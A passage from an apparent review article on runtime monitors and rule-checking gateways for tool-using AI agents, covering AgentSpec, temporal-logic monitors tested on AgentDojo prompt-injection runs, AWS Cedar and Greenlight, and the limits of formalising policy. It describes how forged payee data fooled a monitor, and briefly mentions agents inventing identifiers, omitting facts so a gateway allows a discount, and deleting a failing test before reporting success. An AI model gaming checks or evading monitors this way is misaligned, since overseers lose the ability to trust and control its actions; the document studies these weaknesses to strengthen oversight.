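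Differences in set-up may account for some of the rest. The Agent-C study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate the customer, while the other study used the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ended conversations after 15 or 30 turns, depending on the agent's model. The other study's results also varied widely between runs. GPT-OSS-20B completed 3.2% of retail tasks in a separate experiment with the same 15-turn limit, against about 21% in the main experiment. Sah and colleagues attribute this gap to randomness in the simulated customer and advise against comparing the two figures, but its size makes differences of a few points hard to interpret.

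Neither study varied these factors one at a time. An easy next step would be to run the audit for invented identifiers on Agent-C's saved traces and the conversations. GPT-5 and Claude may invent customers less often than GPT-OSS-20B does, in which case the 100% figure would fall only a little for them, though it could fall much further for the Qwen models.

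## Monitors that read an agent's record of actions

Agent-C could look up an order's owner in the retailer's database whenever a rule required it. But many monitors have little information beyond the agent's trace, which may lack the facts that a rule depends on.

### Trigger, check and response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a rule language for runtime monitors. Each AgentSpec rule has a trigger, which is an event such as a proposed action or a change in the agent's surroundings; a check, which is a set of conditions that must all hold; and a response. The monitor can respond by asking the user, making the language model re-examine its decision, running a different action or stopping the agent. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The rule for transfers is:

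```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent proposes a transfer, the monitor checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm the transfer. The developer has to supply the function behind is_to_family_member, and the rule depends on that function being accurate. Wang and colleagues mention that a new employee might also be called Bob. A function that compared first names would let a payment to him through without the user's confirmation.

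They tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent and then had o1, a language model from OpenAI, write rules for the same tasks.

| Agent | Researchers' own rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code-writing | prevented over 90% of unsafe executions | identified 87.26% of risky code |
| Household robot | eliminated all hazardous actions in ten categories of task | 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall |
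| Driving | prevented every traffic-law violation in the tested scenarios | prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios |

The checks took milliseconds. For the household robot, about one in 22 alarms from o1's rules was false, and the rules missed 29% of the hazards. The perfect scores in the middle column come from benchmarks with known hazards, so people could write rules for them. AgentSpec did worse on the airline tasks in the Agent-C study.

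### Replaying recorded attacks

A more expressive language can state rules about a whole history, such as "delete this file only if someone approved deleting this file". In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much such rules help on existing data. They used metric first-order temporal logic, which extends ordinary temporal logic with variables for data and limits on elapsed time. They converted agent runs that other researchers had recorded into event logs and replayed these through formal monitors.

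Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in emails or other content tries to divert an agent from its user's task. The main analysis covers 6,680 attacked and 123 ordinary runs of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The second source, STAC, contains 483 attacks that consist of several steps, each harmless by itself. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, which require an earlier approval for deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, and operating devices or changing settings. The first is

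□ ∀a ( destructive(a) → ♦ approved(a) )

where □ means "at every step" and ♦ means "at this step or an earlier one".

The rules raised an alarm in 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC attacks. In just over half of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the alarm came early enough to prevent the final harmful call. But the rules also raised an alarm in 36 of the 123 ordinary runs, or 29.3%. STAC contains only attacks, so it has no false-alarm rate. Results differed widely between tasks. In banking, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but raised false alarms in 79.2% of ordinary runs, because attackers and customers both want the agent to make payments.

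The temporal part of the rules contributed almost nothing. AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so every risky action set off an alarm, and a list of suspicious verbs would have worked as well. In the STAC log, the rules could refer to 357 events, and 347 of them set off alarms. Four monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, agreed on all 347. Their agreement confirms that the software applied the rules correctly, but there was little history for the rules to check.

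Better extraction would not find approvals in AgentDojo, because each run has only one user message and the user never gets a chance to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues also searched 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, where the simulated customer replies throughout. In 52.5% of them, the customer explicitly gave permission before the agent changed any data. The customer's statement is better evidence of permission than a call to Agent-C's action_confirmed tool, which the model makes itself. But 88.7% of the runs changed data, and in about four in ten of those, either the agent never obtained permission or the search missed it.

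They conclude that the value of monitoring depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express. This is clearest for rules with time limits. None of the attack collections records when events happened, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test a rule under which consent expires after 24 hours. The monitor handled those logs correctly, which shows that the language works, but the test doesn't measure how often real agents rely on expired consent.

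Even the events that a log does contain must be translated into the rule's terms. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by searching their names for fragments such as "delete" or "pay", and originally counted any name containing "ack", for "acknowledge", as an approval. Because "slack" also contains "ack", 595 calls that invited people to a Slack workspace or removed them from it counted as approvals and suppressed every later alarm in the same run. The formula was correct, but the name search matched the wrong calls to its term "approved". Fixing this and a similar error raised the detection rate on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

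### A payment whose origin is missing

Suppose a banking agent makes three calls: it reads the inbox, fetches past transactions and sends money. In one run, the inbox holds an invoice from a supplier whose account appears among the past transactions. In another, the account number appears only in an email from a stranger. A reasonable rule is to pay only accounts that appear in earlier account data:

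□ ∀p ( transfer(p) → ♦ known_payee(p) )

AgentDojo records what each tool returned, so Kekatos and colleagues could evaluate this rule. The rule raised false alarms in 6 of 25 ordinary banking runs, compared with 11 for an alarm on every unapproved transfer, but it detected only 70.0% of successful attacks, compared with 79.2%.

Now imagine a log that keeps each call and its arguments but not the results. Let X be the account that receives the money in both runs. The two logs are then identical:

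read_inbox(), get_transactions(), send_money(X)

The rule permits the payment if get_transactions returned X and forbids it if X came only from the email. The log doesn't record where X came from, so no formula, however expressive, can distinguish the two runs. The monitor can only block both payments, which delays the supplier's money, or allow both, which lets money go to the stranger.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, states the general condition. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives from a run τ, and b(τ) the correct answer for that run. A monitor can give the correct answer on every run in a set H if and only if, for all τ and τ′ in H,

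obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⇒ b(τ) = b(τ′)

This applies the earlier test for a sufficient set of variables to whole histories. Removing events that seem irrelevant can also violate the condition. For example, if an approval is valid for the next six events, a filter that discards routine diagnostics makes an old approval look more recent than it is.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every log entry have twelve fields, including the source of the data, an approval number, the time, and the state before and after the action. The software that runs the tools has all of this during each call, so recording it would take little extra work. But recording the source helps only if outsiders cannot forge it. When the researchers added text that resembled genuine account or contact data to what the agent had read, the monitor accepted 94% of the payments and 99% of the emails that it had previously flagged.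 They then changed the rule to trust a payee or contact only if it came from the answer to a lookup that the agent itself had made, which reduced both figures to zero. On the original runs, the two versions gave identical results, including detection and false alarms, so a test without this attack would not have revealed the weakness. The stricter rule still fails if someone compromises the lookup tool.

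A trace can also mix actions that took place with attempts that the monitor stopped. Suppose an agent requests a payment without approval, is refused, obtains approval and tries again. A monitor for "the agent never requests an unapproved payment" stays in violation for the rest of the run. If the system blocks requests whenever a violation exists, it refuses the valid request too. Ferrando therefore separates whether the agent ever attempted an unapproved payment, which matters to an auditor, from whether the current request is allowed given the actions that took place.

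He also proves that blocking keeps all completed actions within the rules under four conditions. Every effect must pass through the monitor's checkpoint (a later section describes effects that bypass it). The system must handle checks and effects one at a time, so that nothing changes between a check and its effect. The monitor must reject every request that would break a rule. Finally, the action must not go ahead if the monitor rejects it or crashes.

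### Rules that get lost between agents

When several agents share a job, a safety rule can lose its force as work passes through summaries, messages, tools and other agents. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this constraint drift in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. For example, a user might tell a coding system not to delete anything outside the authentication module. If one agent summarises the job for another as "clean up irrelevant files", the second agent may delete a file outside that module. The second agent has followed the instructions it received, and the final report may look fine.

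Li and colleagues distinguish constraint drift from reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its objective, and from prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions. Constraint drift can happen without either. Their examples include faulty summaries, permission to read a file turning into permission to edit it, a secret key ending up in an internal message, and a deletion that nobody can later show was authorised. An agent under pressure to succeed may also weigh a rule against the task, and delete a failing test before reporting success.

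Constraint drift differs from ontology drift, in which every agent still receives a rule that no longer fits the world, such as the airline's old rule about three cabin classes. In constraint drift, the rule may fit the world but be missing when an agent acts.

Li and colleagues propose keeping safety rules outside the conversation, as signed records with a version number, a scope, an expiry date and a condition that a program can check. Before any critical action, a program would confirm that the agent is working from the current rules, has permission for the action and satisfies each condition. This check would block the cleanup agent's deletion even though the rule was missing from its instructions. It works only if every critical action goes through the program and the program can determine what the action will do. The effect of deleting a named file is easy to determine, but the effect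 of running an unfamiliar script is hard to determine, and Li and colleagues suggest isolating or escalating uncertain cases. A signed rule can also be out of date, so the airline's agents would all receive the old cabin rule intact until somebody revised it or it expired.

### Bounds for failures nobody listed

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) assume that nobody can list an agent's possible failures at design time. They propose using contracts between parts of the system to limit the probability of failure. Each contract consists of an assumption, a guarantee, and the probability that the guarantee holds.

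Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. The user layer checks the plan against the instructions and policy, and rejects a visit during rest hours. The operational layer checks whether current conditions are among those for which the developers certified the robot, and blocks a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer controls movement, for example by limiting the force of the arm and stopping when a resident steps into the corridor. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption. If the guarantees hold with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, then

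Pr(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

If the three layers hold with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the robot is safe in at least 94% of runs, whether or not the layers' failures are related. The exact figure is p_U times the probability that the operational layer holds given that the user layer does, times the probability that the functional layer holds given that both of the others do.

The paper also contains an intermediate formula, which takes the first bound and adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. As printed, it isn't a valid lower bound. Suppose all three layers rely on the same language model, fail together in 10% of runs and otherwise work. Each guarantee then holds with probability 0.9, and each of the three pairs fails together with probability 0.1. The formula gives 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, but the system is safe only 90% of the time. Subtracting the probability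 that all three layers fail together corrects the formula. The error matters in practice because Bensalem and colleagues expect layers that share a model to fail together.

Even the correct bounds depend on probabilities estimated from recorded runs. These estimates apply only to the tested model under similar conditions, so a new model requires new runs. Because each step of an agent's trace depends on earlier steps, the usual formulas for independent samples do not apply, and Bensalem and colleagues leave finding a replacement as an open problem. Their framework also covers only a single agent, not the handovers between agents in which constraint drift occurs.

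In these formulas, "safe" means that all three guarantees hold, and people have to write those guarantees. If an airline's user layer had no guarantee about flown legs, every refund of a half-flown trip would count as a success and leave the estimated safety unchanged. With contracts, people don't have to list the causes of failure, but they still have to define failure well enough to recognise it.

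### How strong the evidence is

The survey by Dantas and colleagues is a systematic review that follows PRISMA, a reporting standard common in medicine. They searched six databases in May 2026, screened 71 records, read 47 in full and kept 38 studies. They then rated the evidence for nine main claims using GRADE, a medical scale that runs from High to Very Low. A Very Low rating means the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one.

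Seven of the nine claims received this rating. They include the claim that monitors achieve 100% conformance in closed domains, which rests on Agent-C and AgentSpec, and the claim that enforcement lowers the safe success rate, although that rate never fell in the Verifier Tax results. The two claims that reached Moderate are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a 2024 safety benchmark and that language models usually produce grammatically valid temporal logic. Neither is evidence that a monitor works. The scale was also lenient, because Dantas and colleagues started every claim at High, whereas GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low.

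One person selected the review's 38 studies. In September 2026, three of the authors screened the results of a repeated search and found 11 relevant papers that the review had missed. They also judged three of the 38 to be outside the review's stated scope.

Dantas and colleagues conclude that no existing approach combines soundness, completeness, scalability, semantic grounding and preserved utility. Roughly, such an approach would let no violation through, reach a verdict on every plan, handle long plans, use rules that mean what people intended and leave the agent able to do its work. The review omits too many papers to establish this for the whole field. Soteria, which is not among the 38 studies, comes closer than most, but it lacks completeness and depends on rules that people corrected by hand.

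## Amazon's tools for turning company policy into logic

Soteria required a few hours of manual work per benchmark to correct formulas that a language model had drafted. A company with hundreds of pages of policy and no logicians would need more help. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, sells three products that offer it. Automated Reasoning checks compare a model's written answers with a company's policy. Policy in AgentCore controls which tool calls an agent may make. AWS Greenlight, in preview since 1 December 2026, drafts rules for agents and checks them for conflicts. All three can use a language model to turn English into logic, and each then uses software to apply the logic exactly.

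### From a handbook to a formula

Automated Reasoning checks belong to Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for applications built on language models. The customer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and the service extracts variables and rules from it. The running example in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a page of product documentation, is about parental leave. Its variables are whether an employee works full-time, how many months she has been employed and whether she is eligible. The rule is

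(isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12) → eligibleForParentalLeave

The service translates the policy into rules before deployment, so people have time to review them. To help reviewers, it produces a fidelity report that links each rule to the statements it came from and gives two scores between 0 and 1. The accuracy score measures how faithfully the rules represent the document, and the coverage score measures how much of the document they represent. The coverage score doesn't measure how many of the situations an agent meets are covered by the rules. If a handbook never mentions adoption, the rules can represent every sentence of it and score 1 for coverage, but still include no rule for an adoptive parent.

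A separate translation happens each time the application answers a user. Suppose an employee says she is full-time and has been with the company for 18 months, and asks whether she can take parental leave. The chatbot says yes. Several language models independently translate this exchange into premises (isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18) and a claim (eligibleForParentalLeave = true). If enough of the translations are logically equivalent, a solver checks the claim against the rule. The customer sets the threshold for agreement. A threshold of 0.9 produces more reports of ambiguity, while 0.5 lets more wrong translations through. Even full agreement doesn't guarantee a correct translation, since the models may all make the same mistake.

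AWS acknowledges that the translations of answers may contain errors, and calls the variable descriptions the most important factor in their accuracy. If tenureMonths is described only as "How long the employee has worked", the models may not convert "2 years" into 24. AWS therefore recommends a description that defines the variable as the number of complete months of continuous employment and instructs the models to convert years to months.

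This creates a new problem for an employee who has worked for 12 months and three weeks. She meets the English rule, which requires more than 12 months of service, but she has only 12 complete months. Since 12 is not greater than 12, the solver can't prove that she is eligible. The rule and the description each look fine alone, so a reader can see the error only by reading them together.

### The seven verdicts

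The documentation lists seven possible results. The examples in the right-hand column assume that the parental-leave rule is the only rule in the policy.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The rules and premises prove the claim | A full-time employee with 18 months' service is told she is eligible |
| INVALID | The rules and premises contradict the claim | The same employee is told she is not eligible |
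| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false | A part-time employee is told she is eligible |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises or the rules contradict each other | An employee says she is both full-time and part-time |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The translating models disagree too much | Some models convert "2 years" to 24 months and others don't |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The input exceeds what the service can process | A very long answer, or one that requires exponents |
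| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text does not fit the policy's variables | A question about parking |

The solver doesn't return INVALID for the part-time employee, although most people would read the rule as saying that only full-time staff with over a year's service qualify. The formula gives only a sufficient condition for eligibility, so it leaves open whether other people are eligible too, much as an OWL reasoner treats missing statements as unknown. With this rule alone, the solver can never reject a mistaken "yes". To catch one, the policy also needs the converse, eligibleForParentalLeave → (isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12). But with the converse added, the employee with 12 months and three weeks would get INVALID for a correct "yes".

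According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks only report findings and don't block anything, so the developer decides what to do next. If an answer is SATISFIABLE, the documentation suggests rewriting it, asking the user for the missing facts, or sending it with a caveat. The checks also don't protect against prompt injection, and will validate manipulated text like any other.

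Both documentation pages warn about unmodelled states, using the example of a student who says "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the verdict may be VALID. This is the same problem as the half-flown trip. Unlike the ticket monitor, the service reports text it could not translate, and AWS expects it to list the fake note there, which gives the developer a chance to notice the missing variable. But this works only if the student mentions that the note is fake, and a customer who wants a refund has no particular reason to mention that she flew this morning.

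### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS made the checks generally available in August 2025 and advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". The announcement, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), does not define this measure, describe a test set or give an average. It walks through a mortgage policy in which every test passes, but this demonstration uses only a handful of examples.

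The 1% presumably comes from translation, because a solver that works properly makes no mistakes about the formulas it receives. The figure could mean several things. If it is the share of all answers that get the right verdict, a service that checks 1,000 answers gives ten wrong verdicts. If 50 of the answers are wrong, and all ten wrong verdicts mark such answers VALID, the service misses a fifth of what it was meant to catch. If the figure is instead the share of VALID verdicts that are correct, the service could reach 99% by marking only 100 of the 1,000 answers VALID and getting one of those wrong, which would tell a customer little about the other 900. Raising the confidence threshold moves the service toward this second case, because it then gives fewer definite verdicts but more reliable ones.

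On either reading, the figure doesn't measure the quality of the policy itself. In June 2026 AWS added tools that help customers improve their policies. The announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), states that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

### Cedar rules at a gateway

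A chatbot can describe the refund policy perfectly and then issue a refund that violates it. AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, therefore has a separate product that checks actions. It became generally available in March 2026 and, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes, it works at a gateway between the agent and its tools. Every tool call that passes through the gateway has to satisfy rules written in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules that AWS developed. Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer, gives an example on his blog, which shortens to this:

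```
permit (principal, action == "process_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };
```

If the agent proposes a refund of $300, the gateway reads the amount from the call and lets the call through. It blocks a refund of $500 because no rule permits one. Cedar also has "forbid" rules, which override every "permit" regardless of their order.

A tool call already has named fields with values, so the gateway can check it while the agent is working without translating English, the least reliable step of Automated Reasoning checks. The company's policy still has to be translated into Cedar. Administrators can write the Cedar themselves, or describe a rule in English and have a language model write it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how AWS checks the model's drafts. A program first confirms that the tools and fields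 in the draft exist. A second program, Cedar Analysis, converts the draft into a formula and looks for signs of a mistake, such as a rule that allows everything or contains conditions that can never be true. The results go back to the model so that it can correct the draft.

The values that a rule refers to come from different sources, some more trustworthy than others. In one of AWS's examples, an agent may give a bulk discount to platinum customers who order at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited editions or seasonal specials. The customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the language model can't alter. The quantity and product types come from the tool call, which the model wrote. The gateway rejects any value outside the permitted range, as AWS points out, but it accepts a false value within the range. If the agent leaves "limited_edition" off the list of product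 types, the exception doesn't apply and the gateway allows the discount. The discount tool might look up the products and refuse, but the Cedar rule doesn't require it to. The invented customers in the τ-bench study are an example of the same weakness, involving names rather than products.

Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, which helps make it possible to analyse every rule automatically. This also meant that the gateway checked each call in isolation. Amazon's announcement of the product gives the rule "Block all refunds from customers when the reimbursement amount is greater than $1,000". A customer who receives two refunds of $600 gets back $1,200 in total, but each call is under the limit. Whether that breaks the rule depends on what the company meant by "the reimbursement amount".

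AWS dealt with this in August 2026 by adding temporal policies, written in Dogwood, a new language that extends Cedar. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up a customer's account and then transfers money to a different one. A temporal policy can require the transfer to use the account number that the lookup returned. It can also add up an agent's spending, require steps to follow a set order, or require a recorded approval from a person. These rules, now in a commercial product, are much the same as those that Agent-C and Soteria enforce. The policies apply to the agent's actions in the current session, so a spending limit of this kind would not by itself stop two $600 refunds made in separate sessions.

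### What a solver catches

Google offers a good illustration of the errors that a solver can find. Its Common Expression Language (CEL) expresses access rules for Google and many other cloud systems, and AI agents increasingly write those rules. On 18 August 2026 Google announced a verifier for CEL built on Z3, the solver that Agent-C uses. Digital Magazin's *Google lässt den Z3-Theorembeweiser über KI-geschriebene Zugriffsregeln wachen* goes through the examples. In one of them, an engineer writes a rule about ports, the numbers that direct network traffic to the right program on a computer:

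port > 1024 ∨ port ≤ 80

The engineer assumes that every request satisfies one condition or the other. To test this, the verifier asks Z3 for a port that satisfies neither, which means finding a number with

port ≤ 1024 ∧ port > 80

Z3 returns 81, one of the 944 ports in the gap from 81 to 1024. An ordinary test might well have found the problem, even if, as Digital Magazin suggests, hardly anyone would have thought to test port 81. Testing any port in the gap would have revealed it, including 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic.

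Another example makes a stronger case for the solver. A rule allows ports 80 and 443 in the production environment only, and an AI agent tidies it up:

before: (is_prod ∧ port = 80) ∨ (is_prod ∧ port = 443)

after: is_prod ∧ port = 80 ∨ port = 443

Since "and" binds more tightly than "or", the new version allows port 443 everywhere. The verifier reports a violation, with port 443 outside production as the counterexample. Once someone corrects the brackets, the verifier confirms that the two versions agree on every possible input, which no number of tests could establish. The verifier returns "Inconclusive" if a rule calls a function it can't analyze.

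In both examples, Z3 makes a comparison, first between the port rule and the engineer's assumption that every port passes, and then between the tidied rule and the original. The verifier can also compare a rule with a separately written requirement, such as that a privileged program never runs in production without approval unless an administrator requests it. Cedar Analysis similarly compares old and new versions of a policy. In AWS's example, an administrator changes the ban on discounts for limited editions so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old policy blocked, now gets the discount, so the analysis labels the new version "More permissive", even though the extra condition makes the rule look stricter.

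A solver can detect some mistakes from the rules alone. If a rule requires the customer's tier to be both gold and platinum, no customer can satisfy it, and the author almost certainly meant "or". If one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for them, the permission never takes effect. But if a language model writes 5,000 where the handbook has 500, the resulting rule still refers to real fields, permits some refunds and blocks others. The solver can't detect that error without an older version or a separately written requirement to compare the rule with.

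### One rule's route through Greenlight

Shawn Bice, AWS's vice-president for AI services, said in InfoCom's *Shawn Bice, VP of AI Services AWS* (2026) that many companies' agent projects remain pilots because the companies aren't sure they can leave an agent unsupervised. Greenlight is meant to reassure them. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes its steps. As an invented example, suppose an airline's manual forbids the agent to cancel a trip once the customer has flown any part of it.

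The airline's team chooses the material that Greenlight may use, such as manuals, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. A language model reads it and drafts rules. One might let the agent cancel a reservation only after a lookup has shown that the customer hasn't flown any part of it. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning to look for rules that conflict and for ways the agent could reach systems it has no permission to use. Suppose another document lets agents cancel any trip affected by a storm. The two rules would conflict for a customer who has flown out and can't get home because of a storm. Greenlight can point out the conflict, but the airline has to decide how to treat that customer.

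The team can see which scenarios and recorded calls the rule would block before approving it. Greenlight then deploys the rule to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. When the agent later tries to cancel a half-flown trip, the software compares the call with the rule and blocks it. The agent can neither see nor change the rules, according to UA.News' *Amazon’s AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents*. After deployment, the team can give Greenlight records of what the agent has done, and Greenlight will propose changes for the team to approve.

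The preview is sensible, but it is better at exposing rules that are too strict than rules that are too loose. If the draft blocks legitimate cancellations, they appear on the list and someone will probably complain. But if the model has dropped the clause about flown legs, a reviewer has to notice that refunds for half-flown trips are missing from the list.

Greenlight can also infer unwritten rules from agents' past behaviour and from graphs of a company's data, a subject of the next section. Past behaviour may contain knowledge that manuals omit, but it may also contain mistakes. If earlier agents regularly refunded half-flown trips against policy, Greenlight could infer that such refunds are allowed.

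Greenlight is still in preview, and it is too early to know how well any of this works. According to Help Net Security, Delta Air Lines intends to use Greenlight to keep its agents within company rules. LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company, wants to use it to check agents against the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks.

### "No chance of misinterpretation"

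When Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, presented Greenlight, he argued that an agent's small errors accumulate, ITWeb reports. He said that an agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps has only about a 35% chance of getting everything right over 1,000 steps. The figure is closer to 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and it assumes that mistakes are independent and that a single one spoils the job. Garman then claimed that mathematical logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule.

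Bice was more careful in an interview with the Czech magazine Computertrends (*AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*). He said that a proof applies only to the policies and the system that the organisation has specified and modelled. He also called Greenlight one tool among several and said there was no miracle solution for AI safety.

This is compatible with what Garman claims about specified rules, provided that every action goes through the gateway and the software works, but not with what Garman claims about misinterpretation. Although a solver can't misinterpret a formula, the language model that writes the formula can misinterpret the manual. Greenlight gives people a chance to catch such errors before they approve a rule, which would be unnecessary if misinterpretation were impossible. Garman's arithmetic doesn't apply to these errors, because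 a mistranslated rule gives the wrong verdict every time the relevant case comes up, rather than at random in one step out of a thousand. For a common case, that could be worse than an agent that sometimes makes mistakes.

The word "coverage" can cause a similar confusion. In *Prove It, Part 2*, an AWS article for start-ups, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) write that automated reasoning controls agent actions "with full coverage". This may well be true if it means that the software checks every action against the rules. But a customer might take it to mean that the rules give the right answer for every action, which no proof of this kind can establish.

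Bice likes to use chess to explain the difference between an instruction and a rule. The game itself, not a prompt, determines how the pieces move. But in chess, the position on the board and a few other facts, such as whose turn it is, settle which moves are legal, and nothing outside the game can change that. An airline's rules are meant to describe a business in which facts outside the model matter all the time. In the same interview, Bice gave the airline rule of never leaving a passenger stranded, which still requires somebody to define "stranded".

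### How often the translation is right

The best-known measurement of this problem is Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark by Max Zuo and colleagues for translating descriptions of planning puzzles into a formal planning language. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced valid syntax in 96.1% of cases and the correct meaning in 24.8%. A syntax check would have passed nearly all of the translations, although about three-quarters of them described a different puzzle. GPT-4o is an old model, so we can infer little from the 24.8% about how accurate Amazon's products are, but the gap still shows that valid syntax doesn't guarantee correct meaning.

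Later evidence is better but patchy. In the AgentSpec study, the rules that o1 wrote for a household robot seldom raised false alarms but missed 29% of the hazards. AWS states that feedback from Cedar Analysis significantly improves the accuracy of generated rules, but gives no numbers.

Translations of company policy are also harder to score than translations of planning puzzles. Zuo and colleagues had a reference translation for each description, so a program could decide whether a model's version was equivalent. A company has no reference, since producing one is the task. There may not be a single correct translation either, because some clauses are ambiguous, as Cao found in the τ²-Bench policies. A language model has to pick one reading of such a clause. Comparing several translations, as Automated Reasoning checks do with answers, could help, because disagreement between models is a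 sign that the text is unclear.

### Words like "reasonable"

Some words are hard to translate into logic even when everyone agrees on what the sentence means. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in 1958, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule clearly applies to a car, but the word "vehicle" alone doesn't settle whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general terms have a core of clear cases and a penumbra of doubtful ones, which someone has to decide as they arise. He later called this feature of language open texture. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. He asked whether the rule would stop patriots from mounting a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial.

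Airline policies are full of such terms. Suppose one allows agents to refund "reasonable" expenses after a long delay. An engineer could create a yes/no variable called isReasonable and write

refund → isReasonable

A solver can enforce this formula without error, but something still has to set the variable. If a language model sets it, the model makes the entire decision, and the proof only confirms that the agent followed it. The engineer could instead replace "reasonable" with a number, such as a $150 limit, but this makes the rule exact by changing its meaning. It would allow $149 for champagne and refuse $151 for a wheelchair-accessible taxi. Sending every claim to a person would preserve the word's meaning but give up the automation.

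The limit may still be the best choice. Companies often give their human staff fixed limits too, because a rule that is wrong in a few cases can be less trouble than arguing about every case. But the company has changed its policy in order to formalise it, and it should make that decision knowingly. It can't do so if a language model turns "reasonable" into a number without the company noticing.

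"Stranded" raises the same difficulty. A passenger with a hotel room and a seat on tomorrow's first flight may not count as stranded, unless she has a funeral to attend this afternoon. An airline can write rules about the length of the delay, and perhaps about whether she has a hotel room, but the list of circumstances that matter has no obvious end.

### Judgement instead of rules

If rules always leave cases out, one might prefer to train an agent to judge well. Anthropic generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. Its main reason, familiar from McCarthy and Smith, is that rules often don't account for a situation, and following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose. An agent with good judgement can adapt to the new situation and weigh considerations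 that nobody thought of when writing the rule.

Another reason Anthropic gives is that teaching a model a narrow rule may affect its behaviour more broadly. If a model learned always to recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional topic, even when this doesn't serve the person, it might come to see itself as something that cares more about protecting itself than about helping. This argument against training rules into a model applies much less to a gateway, which enforces rules without changing the model.

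The constitution also acknowledges that rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder to talk a model into bad behaviour. Anthropic therefore keeps a few absolute prohibitions where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties.

AWS recommends treating the language model as an untrusted actor, because it can invent things and because text planted in an email or web page can redirect it. Cedar gives the same decision whenever it receives the same request. An auditor can read the rule behind a decision, and a solver can determine what the rule does with every possible input. Nobody can check a model's judgement this way. Developers can test it on thousands of cases, but a slightly different wording may produce a different decision, and they have to test each new version of the model again.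 In the Agent-C study, GPT-5 often broke airline rules that were in its prompt, which is evidence that good general training isn't enough.

Still, an auditor who reads the logs learns only whether the agent followed the rules. The refund for the half-flown trip would pass such an audit, with a record of the exact rule that allowed it. A model with good judgement might notice the morning's flight in the customer's reservation and decline to cancel, even though the gateway would have allowed it. A well-trained model can therefore sometimes make up for a faulty rule that permits too much. But when a faulty rule forbids the right action, such as paying $151 for the wheelchair taxi, the model can at most pass the passenger to someone with the authority to pay.

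## Business ontologies as the reference for agent behaviour

Developers can use a company's ontology to constrain an agent in three ways. They can paste it into the model's context, where the model may follow or ignore it. They can build it into the tools, so that a tool accepts only values the ontology contains. Or they can have a program check each action against the ontology's rules before the agent takes it. Some developers also use the ontology to test the agent, which makes gaps in the ontology harder to notice.

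### Definitions in the prompt

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, tested the first method. Their ontologies describe roles (for example, what a compliance analyst cares about and may approve), the domain (terms, regulations, and business metrics with their healthy ranges) and handovers between roles. They wrote ten tasks for each of five regulated industries, two of them in Vietnam, and gave each task to Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 4 26B under four conditions: no domain information; eight paragraphs of ordinary text drawn from the ontology's source documents; the structured ontology; and the structured ontology with a second model scoring the answer afterwards. They ran each task three times per condition, which produced 600 answers per model and 1,800 in total.

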